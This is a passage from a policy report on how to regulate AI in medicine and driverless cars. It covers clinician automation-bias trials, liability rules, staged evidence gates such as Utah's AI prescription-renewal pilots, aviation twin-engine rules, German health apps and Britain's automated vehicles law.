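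The review test is based on the assumption that explanations help. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which had 457 American hospital clinicians diagnose written cases of acute breathing failure that came with chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also explained its answer by highlighting the relevant parts of the X-ray. A model with a built-in bias, such as assuming that very old patients had pneumonia, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With highlighting, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference too small to be statistically significant, even though the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease.

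These experiments are limited evidence about exempt software because they used mammograms, knee scans and chest X-rays, and the FDA would still regulate programs that read such images. Highlighted X-rays are also a cruder explanation than the plain-language summary of methods and evidence that the FDA recommends. In the closest test of exempt software, doctors read text advice about a written case.

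Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan and published it in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 44 physicians six written cases and 75 minutes, and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside their usual references. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

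The trial was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients than with hypothetical ones. But the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many of them would get in a clinic, so urgency alone doesn't explain why they followed bad advice. This weakens the case for the current guidance, which treats time pressure as the main source of the problem. None of these experiments compared a single recommendation with a list of options, so they can't settle whether the FDA was right about that choice in 2022 or in 2026.

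Clinicians may also get worse at checking over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centers may have contributed to the drop, but the result is consistent with the worry that people lose skills they stop practicing.

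### Trials in which the software helped

Refusing good advice also hurts patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for written cases. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians mostly didn't benefit from a tool that outperformed them, which is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. But in a 2025 study of 92 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher when deciding how to manage a patient.

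The best evidence from real care comes from breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists or to screening in which an AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Follow-up published in 2026 found no increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings, which is where tumors would show up if relying on the AI had led radiologists to miss them.

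In Kenya, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that the clinic chain Penda Health had built into its records system with OpenAI. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors. The tool didn't significantly change how many patients later reported feeling no better. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but the design is still worth copying. The tool reviewed what the clinician had already written and interrupted only when it detected a likely problem, so clinicians had to form their own opinion first and could check the tool against it.

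MASAI's system read images, so it would need clearance under US rules. Penda's tool works from written notes and might be exempt. Both had been tested in large studies, but the exemption would apply equally to an untested rival of Penda's tool.

### Who gets sued

A patient hurt by bad advice from software will usually sue the clinician first. The question in a malpractice case is whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful one would have, and following the software's recommendation is not a complete defense. The patient may also sue the hospital, which is generally responsible for its employees' mistakes and may be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining the software.

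Suing the developer is harder. Some courts have doubted whether software is a "product" for purposes of product liability, and the patient has to show that the software, rather than the doctor's decision, caused the injury. The exemption gives the developer a ready argument on causation, since it built the program on the understanding that a professional would check it. Federal preemption is not usually the obstacle. The protection in *Riegel* covers fully approved devices, which make up only 21 of the AI devices on the FDA's list, while cleared devices fall under the less protective *Lohr*. The developer of an exempt program has no federal approval to use as a defense.

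Jurors' attitudes may give doctors a reason to agree with AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. When the AI had missed it too, 50% did, though the drop from 56% could be due to chance. This pressure to agree would be useful when the software is good, but it would also give doctors a reason to defer to software that is often wrong.

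### How clinicians assign blame

Clinicians would spread the responsibility differently. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians, about AI that prescribes by itself. This had become a practical question after Utah began letting an AI renew prescriptions. No more than 5% supported its use for any kind of new prescription. The most popular use, renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complicated conditions, had 23.5% support.

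The survey described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed. It asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 5, the responsibility of each party: the developer, the regulator that cleared the system, the health system that deployed it, the patient's clinician and the patient. In two versions, the AI acted without alerting anyone. In the other two, it sent the case to a clinician, who agreed and wrote down why.

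In every version, respondents held the organizations more responsible on average than the clinician and patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had approved the prescription anyway. Respondents always blamed the patient least, even though the patient had consented to the use of AI. They blamed the developer more when the AI had made a high-confidence error without alerting anyone than when it had reported low confidence.

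LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians will accept more liability if the AI shows its confidence level and they can review the case. This is plausible, but clinicians' average responsibility differed by only 0.16 points on a 0-to-5 scale between the low-confidence and high-confidence versions. Most of the respondents came from a single university-linked hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Several feared they would be blamed by default, and one wrote that if clinicians bear any responsibility, "I would never want to use AI."

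This is a problem for the exemption, which relies on clinicians to check the software's advice and make the decision. Some will refuse even good software if they believe they will be blamed for software they can't really evaluate. The survey also suggests what kind of advice they find easiest to check. When the evidence favored no single treatment, 71% wanted to see competing options with confidence scores, which is close to what the FDA preferred in 2022. When the AI had seen too few similar patients, 47% wanted no recommendation at all, which resembles the strategy Wang and colleagues proposed for the knee scans.

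### Europe's rule on automation bias

The EU has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Under its medical device rules, an outside body must assess most programs that inform diagnosis or treatment before they can be sold. AI in such devices will also count as high-risk under the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act will require makers to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output.

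In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone Article 14's application to medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, so there is not yet any European experience to compare with the American approach. The Pakistani trial gives some reason to doubt that awareness will be enough, since its physicians had recently spent 20 hours learning about the faults of AI and still made mistakes by following it.

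## Tying permission to evidence: how much is needed and how stages work

The American exemption for medical software treats tested and untested programs alike. An evidence gate would instead widen permission or legal protection only after a developer has shown specified results. The number of cases the gate should require depends mostly on how rare the feared mistake is.

### What a clean record proves

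Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in a share $p$ of its cases and has just handled $n$ cases without one. The chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which leaves

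$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ test cases, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without a mistake, that limit is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 cases are too few to establish that. The limit rises to about $4.7/n$ if the system makes one mistake during the test and $7.8/n$ if it makes three.

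An earlier RAND report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

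At the time, Google had 55 test cars and 1.3 million autonomous miles. Today's fleets are much larger. A fleet of 3,500 robotaxis averaging 150 miles a day each would cover 275 million miles in about 17 months. But a company can afford a fleet that size only if the cars carry paying passengers, so it needs a good deal of permission before it has the evidence. Regulators can address this by granting permission in stages, where they allow a little use, look at the results, and then allow more.

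### Shortcuts and their weaknesses

Counting events more common than deaths reduces the mileage needed. Kalra and Paddock give human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is no higher than the human one.

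This assumes that software has the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as people do. Human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death. A car that never tailgates or drifts, but occasionally fails to see something at high speed, might cause 80% fewer injuries but have one in ten of them be fatal. It would cause about 15 injuries and 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more deaths than human drivers cause. Waymo's record on serious injuries suggests that its cars aren't like this, but a regulator couldn't have known that from minor crashes alone.

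Simulation is the other way to reduce road testing. A computer can run millions of miles overnight and concentrate on dangerous moments that a test car might meet once a year. But a simulator may omit situations its builders didn't think of. One built by the Uber team behind the Tempe crash might well have left out pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A regulator can check a simulator by using it to predict the rate of some common event, such as hard braking, and comparing the prediction with what happens on the road, which still takes a fair amount of real driving.

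### Utah's three stages

Utah has tried something like an evidence gate for medical AI. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy run a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose software talks to patients about their health, and the service went live in January 2026.

Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly common treatments for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. A licensed clinician must have written the original prescription, and the software cannot renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The software checks a national prescription database, then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. Patients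 pay $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The contract reduces physicians' involvement in three stages. It was published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but all the parties have signed it. The last column applies the rule of three, treating each patient as one case and assuming the physicians find no mistakes.

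| Patients | What physicians check | Error rate that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it | Above 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward | Above 0.24%, counting all 1,250 |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

Even if the system made no mistakes by the end of the second stage, its true error rate could still be 240 in every 100,000 renewals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Renewing an allergy pill that the patient no longer needs does little harm, while renewing a blood thinner for someone with internal bleeding could kill them.

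In the third stage, a rare fault could go unnoticed for months. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, or ten a month. A 5% sample would include one of these mistakes about every two months, and the reviewing physician would still have to recognize it.

The contract sets no minimum performance for moving from one stage to the next. In the safety plan, which the state attached to the contract, Doctronic promises "benchmarks" for the share of requests that the software approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often the pharmacy receives the prescription. Neither the plan nor the rest of the contract gives a figure for any of them. Under the plan, the second stage would begin after patient 250 even if physicians disagreed with the software on one renewal in five.

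The state can also hold the company back by requiring further safeguards or by ending the agreement at any time for any reason. It told the state's medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, so in practice officials decide what counts as enough. They seem to have used that power cautiously, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the service still in its first stage after seven months. But because the standard is unstated, a company doesn't know what to aim for and the public can't tell whether officials have lowered it.

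### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

Accounts of the first stage disagree. A spokesperson for Utah's Department of Commerce told MedPage Today (2026) that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions "of each medication class," and Dinsmore gives the same rule. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello writes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the rule covers the first 250 patients.

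Mello's reading matches the contract Doctronic signed, which refers to the "first 250 patients" and doesn't divide them by drug. The state may be applying the stricter rule anyway, since the office's director can amend the safety plan in writing.

The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, ranging from eye drops to blood thinners. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would take at least 2,250 reviews, and finding no errors would rule out error rates above 1.2% for every class. Reviewing only 250 patients in total would leave some classes barely tested. If ten of those patients took blood thinners, finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 26% for that class.

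### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. The state's office welcomed this caution in a new system and said the office wasn't "rushing" to reduce it.

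When a physician hesitated over a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. That figure is biased in the software's favor because second physicians didn't review the renewals that the first had approved, and they might have objected to some of those.

If the 97% described 250 renewals, seven or eight would have remained in doubt, and the upper limit on the true share in doubt would be between 5% and 6%, far above the 1.2% that a clean record would support. This is not an estimate of harm, because wanting a lab result isn't the same as finding a dangerous mistake.

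The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician wouldn't know about it either. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the medical board points out that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is a fair test of judgment, but it can't detect a mistake that everyone makes because they all lack the same fact. The American College of Physicians similarly objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The state has since begun an outside evaluation.

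There is less evidence about the patients themselves. About three months after the launch, the office said in its update on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits." Harm from an outdated prescription can take a long time to appear. A diuretic may slowly upset a patient's salt levels without causing obvious trouble in the first few months, and the patient might never connect the problem with the renewal.

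### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the state had told them about the agreement only after the service was live, and argued that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce reasoned that patients were getting the normal standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer for the first stage, but the board was mostly worried about the later ones. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) shared that worry, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous."

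The objections led to changes. In May the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician after about 90 days and have recent lab results on file. The state later told the board it had removed one drug and tightened its medical record requirements.

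In its memorandum, the office also considered barring renewals unless Doctronic could obtain the patient's medical records or the patient accepted a free video visit. It recommended that Doctronic only encourage these steps, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude the people the service could help most. The office noted that Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill without a doctor's approval. The comparison is reasonable, though the office concedes that, unlike the software, a pharmacist can see the customer and may know them.

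The board and the office have since set up a joint working group, and the state has asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals. State of Utah slides on the group's work list "no framework for competency, scope, or oversight" as a gap, and the Doctronic contract has the same gap. The program also depends on federal tolerance. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

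Doctronic was still one of four companies with AI pilots in Utah in early October, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Its 12-month agreement ran until October 24 and allows one extension of up to a year.

### What the contract says about blame and advertising

Utah's waiver is narrower than a liability shield. The state agreed not to discipline Doctronic for practicing medicine without a license, and not to discipline the physicians named on the renewals for relying on the software. An injured patient can still sue, because the contract preserves "any legally available remedy."

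Doctronic tried to remove much of that protection through its terms of service. According to the May memorandum, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might not have enforced those terms, but a patient who read them could easily have given up on a claim. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state later listed updated terms among its improvements to the pilot. A regulator that preserves patients' rights in its contract with a company also has to review the terms the company asks patients to accept.

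The agreement is also meant to keep the trial from creating trust before it is earned. It does not "constitute an endorsement or approval" by the state, and Doctronic can't mention it in advertising without written permission. But the state announced the partnership in a news release headed *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, in which the senator who sponsored the sandbox law talked of "building trust in the process." Patients could not have known from that January headline that the evidence was still to come.

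### Nolla's shorter stages

In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health's software write initial prescriptions for acne, also in three stages (Lund 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews them after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

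An error-free record would rule out error rates above 3% after Nolla's first stage and above 0.6% after its second, limits two and a half times as high as Doctronic's. Looser limits make sense for the drugs alone, because the wrong acne cream rarely does lasting damage. But Nolla's software also has to decide whether the patient has acne at all, while Doctronic's starts from a diagnosis that a clinician has already made.

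### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation has a much older gate, and its numbers are public. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' single-engine flying time of a suitable airport, which ruled out the most direct ocean routes. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for, and in 1985 the FAA let TWA fly Boeing 767s across the Atlantic up to 90 minutes from an airport, and later 120. It allowed 180 minutes from 1988 and longer distances under a 2007 rule.

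Each extension depends on how often engines of that type shut down in flight, measured across the world's fleet. The table gives the limits in the 2007 rule. The last column estimates how often both engines would fail, assuming they fail independently.

| Permitted distance from an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Double failures per billion flight-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
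| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 |

The estimate comes from a short formula. If each engine shuts down at a rate $\lambda$ per hour, one of the two stops at a rate of $2\lambda$, and the other then has a chance of about $\lambda T$ of stopping during a diversion of $T$ hours. Double failures therefore occur at a rate of

$$2\lambda^2 T$$

per flight-hour. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter, while doubling the distance only doubles it. The FAA's thresholds tighten fast enough that the estimated risk falls as planes go farther from land.

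This solves the problem that Kalra and Paddock identified. Double engine failures are far too rare to count, but single shutdowns are common enough to measure, and the rate of double failures can be calculated from them. A new combination of airplane and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours in service to qualify. At the highest shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute approval, that would produce about 12 shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Twenty airliners flying 4,000 hours a year would take about 19 months to accumulate those hours. Manufacturers can avoid the wait with an intensive test program, as Boeing did with the 777, which got its 180-minute approval in 1995 before it had carried a passenger.

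The weak assumption is that engines fail independently. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because a badly fitted part caused a fuel leak, and the crew glided the plane to the Azores. The rules are meant to prevent shared causes of failure, for example by discouraging the same mechanic from working on both engines during one visit.

Regulators can also reduce permission when new evidence reveals a risk. In 2018 the FAA required Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines to stay within 140 minutes of a diversion airport, down from 330. Compressor blades were cracking, and regulators feared that after one engine failed, the strain on the other might break it too. The airlines kept flying the planes, but on different routes. Because this restriction is much milder than grounding, a regulator can impose it sooner.

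### German health apps

Germany ties public insurance coverage of health apps to evidence of their benefit. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe apps from a directory run by BfArM, the federal drug and device regulator. An app that has already shown a benefit gets a permanent listing. One with only promising early data can get a provisional listing for 12 months, which BfArM can extend by up to another 12, while its maker runs a proper study. Insurers pay for the app in the meantime.

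The association of public health insurers counted 68 apps that had entered the directory by the end of 2024. Only about one in five had proved a benefit when they entered. By the end of that year, a little over half had permanent listings, which require such proof, about ten had left, and the rest were still being tested. M-sense, a migraine app, was the first to lose its place, in 2022.

So the gate does remove products, which most provisional schemes fail to do, but it was also expensive. Insurers had spent about €234 million on the apps by the end of 2024. Makers set their own prices in the first year, when they had the least evidence, and these averaged more than €500 for a typical three-month prescription. The prices that insurers later negotiated were less than half that. From 2026, a 2024 law ties at least a fifth of the price to results.

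Permanent listings may also be granted a little too generously. Most of the trials compared an app with ordinary care or a waiting list, and patients knew which they were getting and rated their own symptoms. People tend to report feeling better when given something new. The same 2024 law opened the directory to higher-risk apps but denied them provisional listings, so they must prove a medical benefit before being listed. This limit on learning from use is sensible because a faulty insulin calculator could kill someone, a much worse harm than the money wasted on a useless sleep app.

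### California's driverless permits

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

The DMV's revised rules, first proposed in 2025, require a company to test cars for 50,000 miles, or heavy trucks for 500,000 miles, before moving to the next permit stage. The company must also submit a safety case. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates worse than one crash per 17,000 miles. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would still have about a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

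The mileage requirement therefore doesn't prove safety, but it can keep out companies that have barely begun, and it gives the DMV something to compare with the safety case. The state's main protection is its power to take back a permit, as it did with Cruise within weeks of the dragging accident. The revised rules also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, area, speed or operating conditions without suspending the whole permit, much as the FAA did with the 787.

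### What gates cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. Evidence for a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases, and a limit of 0.01% takes 30,000. If a physician needed five minutes to check each renewal, 30,000 checks would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work. At $150 an hour that is $375,000, which is little for a large company but perhaps not for a start-up. The expense also gives the company a reason to hurry. Each check would cost $12.50, about three times the $4 that Doctronic charges for a renewal.

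The delay also has a downside for patients. The Utah memorandum cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans a year die in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Even if that is roughly right, the software might not prevent those deaths, and the later stages of the trial should measure whether it does.

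Small samples can lead a regulator to reject good products as well as approve bad ones. Suppose the regulator wants to keep out any system with an error rate of 2% or more, and a good system has a rate of 0.5%.

| Rule for passing | Cases needed | Chance that the 2% system passes | Chance that the 0.5% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 150 | 5% | 47% |
| Up to three mistakes | 388 | 5% | 87% |

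The two rules protect the public equally well, but the shorter test fails the good system more than half the time, so a careful developer should prefer the longer one. A zero-mistake rule also gives the company a reason to argue that a mistake wasn't a mistake, which is easier when its own physicians are the reviewers.

Software changes are harder to deal with. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals overly cautious. Those overly cautious referrals made up about 9% of all requests. If the software starts approving such cases, its earlier record on easier ones will be weak evidence of how well it will do. Doctronic's plan provides for regular updates but does not restart the count of 250 patients after one. In her commentary, Mello uses the term "scope creep" for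 the general danger that vendors can change a tool substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, because companies would put off fixing faults. Aviation regulators approve a particular airplane and engine in a specified configuration, so the airline knows which changes matter. Congress has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, including the tests each change must pass. A similar plan for Doctronic might let the company correct a misspelled drug name freely but require physicians to review a few hundred cases after any change that raises the approval rate.

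Applicants also tend to write their own tests. Doctronic proposed the stages and benchmarks Utah adopted, and the SELF DRIVE Act would let carmakers choose the criteria for their safety cases. The company usually knows the product best, so its proposal is a reasonable starting point, but it will prefer measures it expects to do well on. Germany requires an institution independent of the maker to write the study plan for a provisional app. The FAA can apply the same shutdown limits to every manufacturer because engines have failed in recognizable ways for decades. Nobody yet has a comparable figure for software that renews prescriptions, although Utah could begin by publishing how often ordinary clinics renew a drug they shouldn't.

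Regulators also need rules for failed tests. If a company can keep repeating a test that a bad system passes 5% of the time, that system has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A regulator can prevent this by requiring companies to register each attempt before it starts and to report all of them, including abandoned ones.

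## Liability rules that speed adoption and keep someone accountable

Even a system that has passed an evidence gate for public use will eventually hurt someone. Companies often ask for a liability shield because they want to know in advance what an accident will cost them. A shield provides that certainty by leaving the injured person to pay. Other rules also settle in advance who pays, but they ensure that the injured person is compensated.

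| Design | What triggers payment | Who pays | Effect on the maker's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving liability (Britain's self-driving cars) | The car causes an accident while driving itself | The car's insurer, which can try to reclaim the money from the maker | Depends on how often insurers reclaim |
| A fund (US vaccines) | An injury on an official list, or proof that the vaccine caused it | All makers, through a levy on each dose | Weak, because safe and unsafe products pay the same levy |
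| Easier proof (EU product law) | An injury from a defect, which a court may presume | The maker | Stronger, especially for testing and record-keeping |
| Earned or expiring protection | An injury that the protection doesn't cover | The maker | Rewards good results, but can also reward hiding bad ones |

### Britain moves the blame from the driver to a company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge" for the person who is in position to take control while an authorized feature drives the car. The user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as when it speeds or runs a red light. They are still responsible for their own fitness to drive, including being sober.

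The immunity depends on evidence about the car. The government can authorize a feature only if the feature can drive the car safely and legally while nobody watches the road. Drivers using Autopilot would get no protection, because Tesla tells them to supervise it.

The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, illegal parking after the person has left the car, or deliberate tampering that makes the feature work where it shouldn't. The most important limit applies when the car signals the person to take over. Once a set period has passed, they are responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have responded. But if they don't respond and the car fails to handle that safely, for example by not stopping, they keep their immunity.

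A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems sets that period at a minimum of 10 seconds, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). A car at 70 mph covers more than 1,000 feet in that time, but 10 seconds may be too short for someone who was asleep or reading. The British government hasn't yet chosen a figure.

The law holds a company responsible instead of the driver. Every authorized car must have an "authorized self-driving entity," which has to keep the car safe and legal throughout its life. If the car breaks a traffic law, regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorization. They can also order it to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance," according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. A company that misleads regulators about safety can be prosecuted.

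### Insurers pay first

The driver's immunity covers only crimes. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation for injuries. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victims without anyone having to prove carelessness or a defect. The person in the driving seat can also claim, which ordinary motor insurance doesn't normally allow. The insurer can then seek the money from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker.

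This could make the maker more careful than ordinary lawsuits do. Suppose a car's software mishandles one kind of roundabout and causes 300 minor crashes that cost £5,000 each, and proving the fault would cost £200,000. No single victim would spend that much. But an insurer with a third of the claims would have £500,000 at stake, so it would have good reason to sue or negotiate a settlement. An insurer with only 20 of the claims would probably pay them and charge owners of that model more. Higher premiums would also put some pressure on the maker if buyers notice them.

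The insurer takes over the victim's claim, so it has to prove, as the victim would have, that the maker was careless or that the product was defective. British courts haven't settled whether software on its own counts as a product. The victim gets paid promptly either way, but if the insurer's claim fails, car owners bear the cost through their premiums and the maker doesn't.

The victim also has to show that the car was driving itself. If it was, the insurer must pay without proof of carelessness, but if a human was driving, the victim must prove that the human was careless. APIL's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2026), a response from an association of personal injury lawyers, points out that a pedestrian has no way to know whether the software or a human was driving. The record that shows who was in control is inside the car.

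The government has said it will consider requiring companies to give crash data to insurers and to keep it for 39 months. But the insurer is the victim's opponent in the claim, so APIL wants victims to have the same access. It also wants courts to assume that the car was driving itself if nobody produces the data. This is sensible because it would remove any advantage in losing the record. APIL also objects to the 39-month limit. An injured five-year-old in England can generally sue until the age of 21, about 16 years after the accident, and the company could have deleted the data by then.

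### When the British rules take effect

The insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they cover only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves. The driver's immunity and the company's duties need further regulations before they take effect. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

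Two parts take effect sooner. Permits for driverless passenger services became available on May 15, 2026. Marketing restrictions begin on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The reserved words include "self-driving" and "driverless" but not "Autopilot."

The permits had little effect at first. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, but under ordinary minicab licenses, which require a human driver who stays legally responsible. At that point no operator in London had finished even the first stage of the driverless permit, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully driverless passenger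 service had yet started in Europe. Britain's rules are carefully designed but have almost no track record. They show that a government can decide who pays before the cars arrive, but they do not yet show that this brings the cars sooner.

The government has yet to decide how safe a car must be for its driver to get immunity. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than the average driver's. The department expects a stricter standard to delay the cars' authorization, but cites research suggesting it could significantly increase public support.

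### A fund in place of lawsuits

The United States replaced most lawsuits over childhood vaccines with a fund after a crisis much like the one over implants. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the last one estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

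Congress responded with a 1986 law that created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began work in 1988. Makers pay a tax into a fund of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. An injured person must claim from the fund before suing the maker.

The program has a table of injuries, each with a time limit. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. People with other injuries have to prove the cause, but not that the maker did anything wrong. The fund also normally pays claimants' lawyers, even when the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable.

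By mid-2025 people had filed more than 28,000 claims. The program had found about 12,000 eligible for payment and dismissed about 13,000, including more than 5,000 that blamed vaccines for autism. It had paid out roughly $5 billion, including legal fees. The number of claims is small relative to the billions of doses given, and in recent decades the program has made about one payment per million doses.

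The law gives the program 240 days to decide a claim, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The fund has enough money, more than $4 billion, but the law allows only eight officials, called special masters, to decide cases. The law also limits payment for pain and suffering to $250,000, an amount Congress set in 1986 that would be more than $700,000 today if it had risen with prices.

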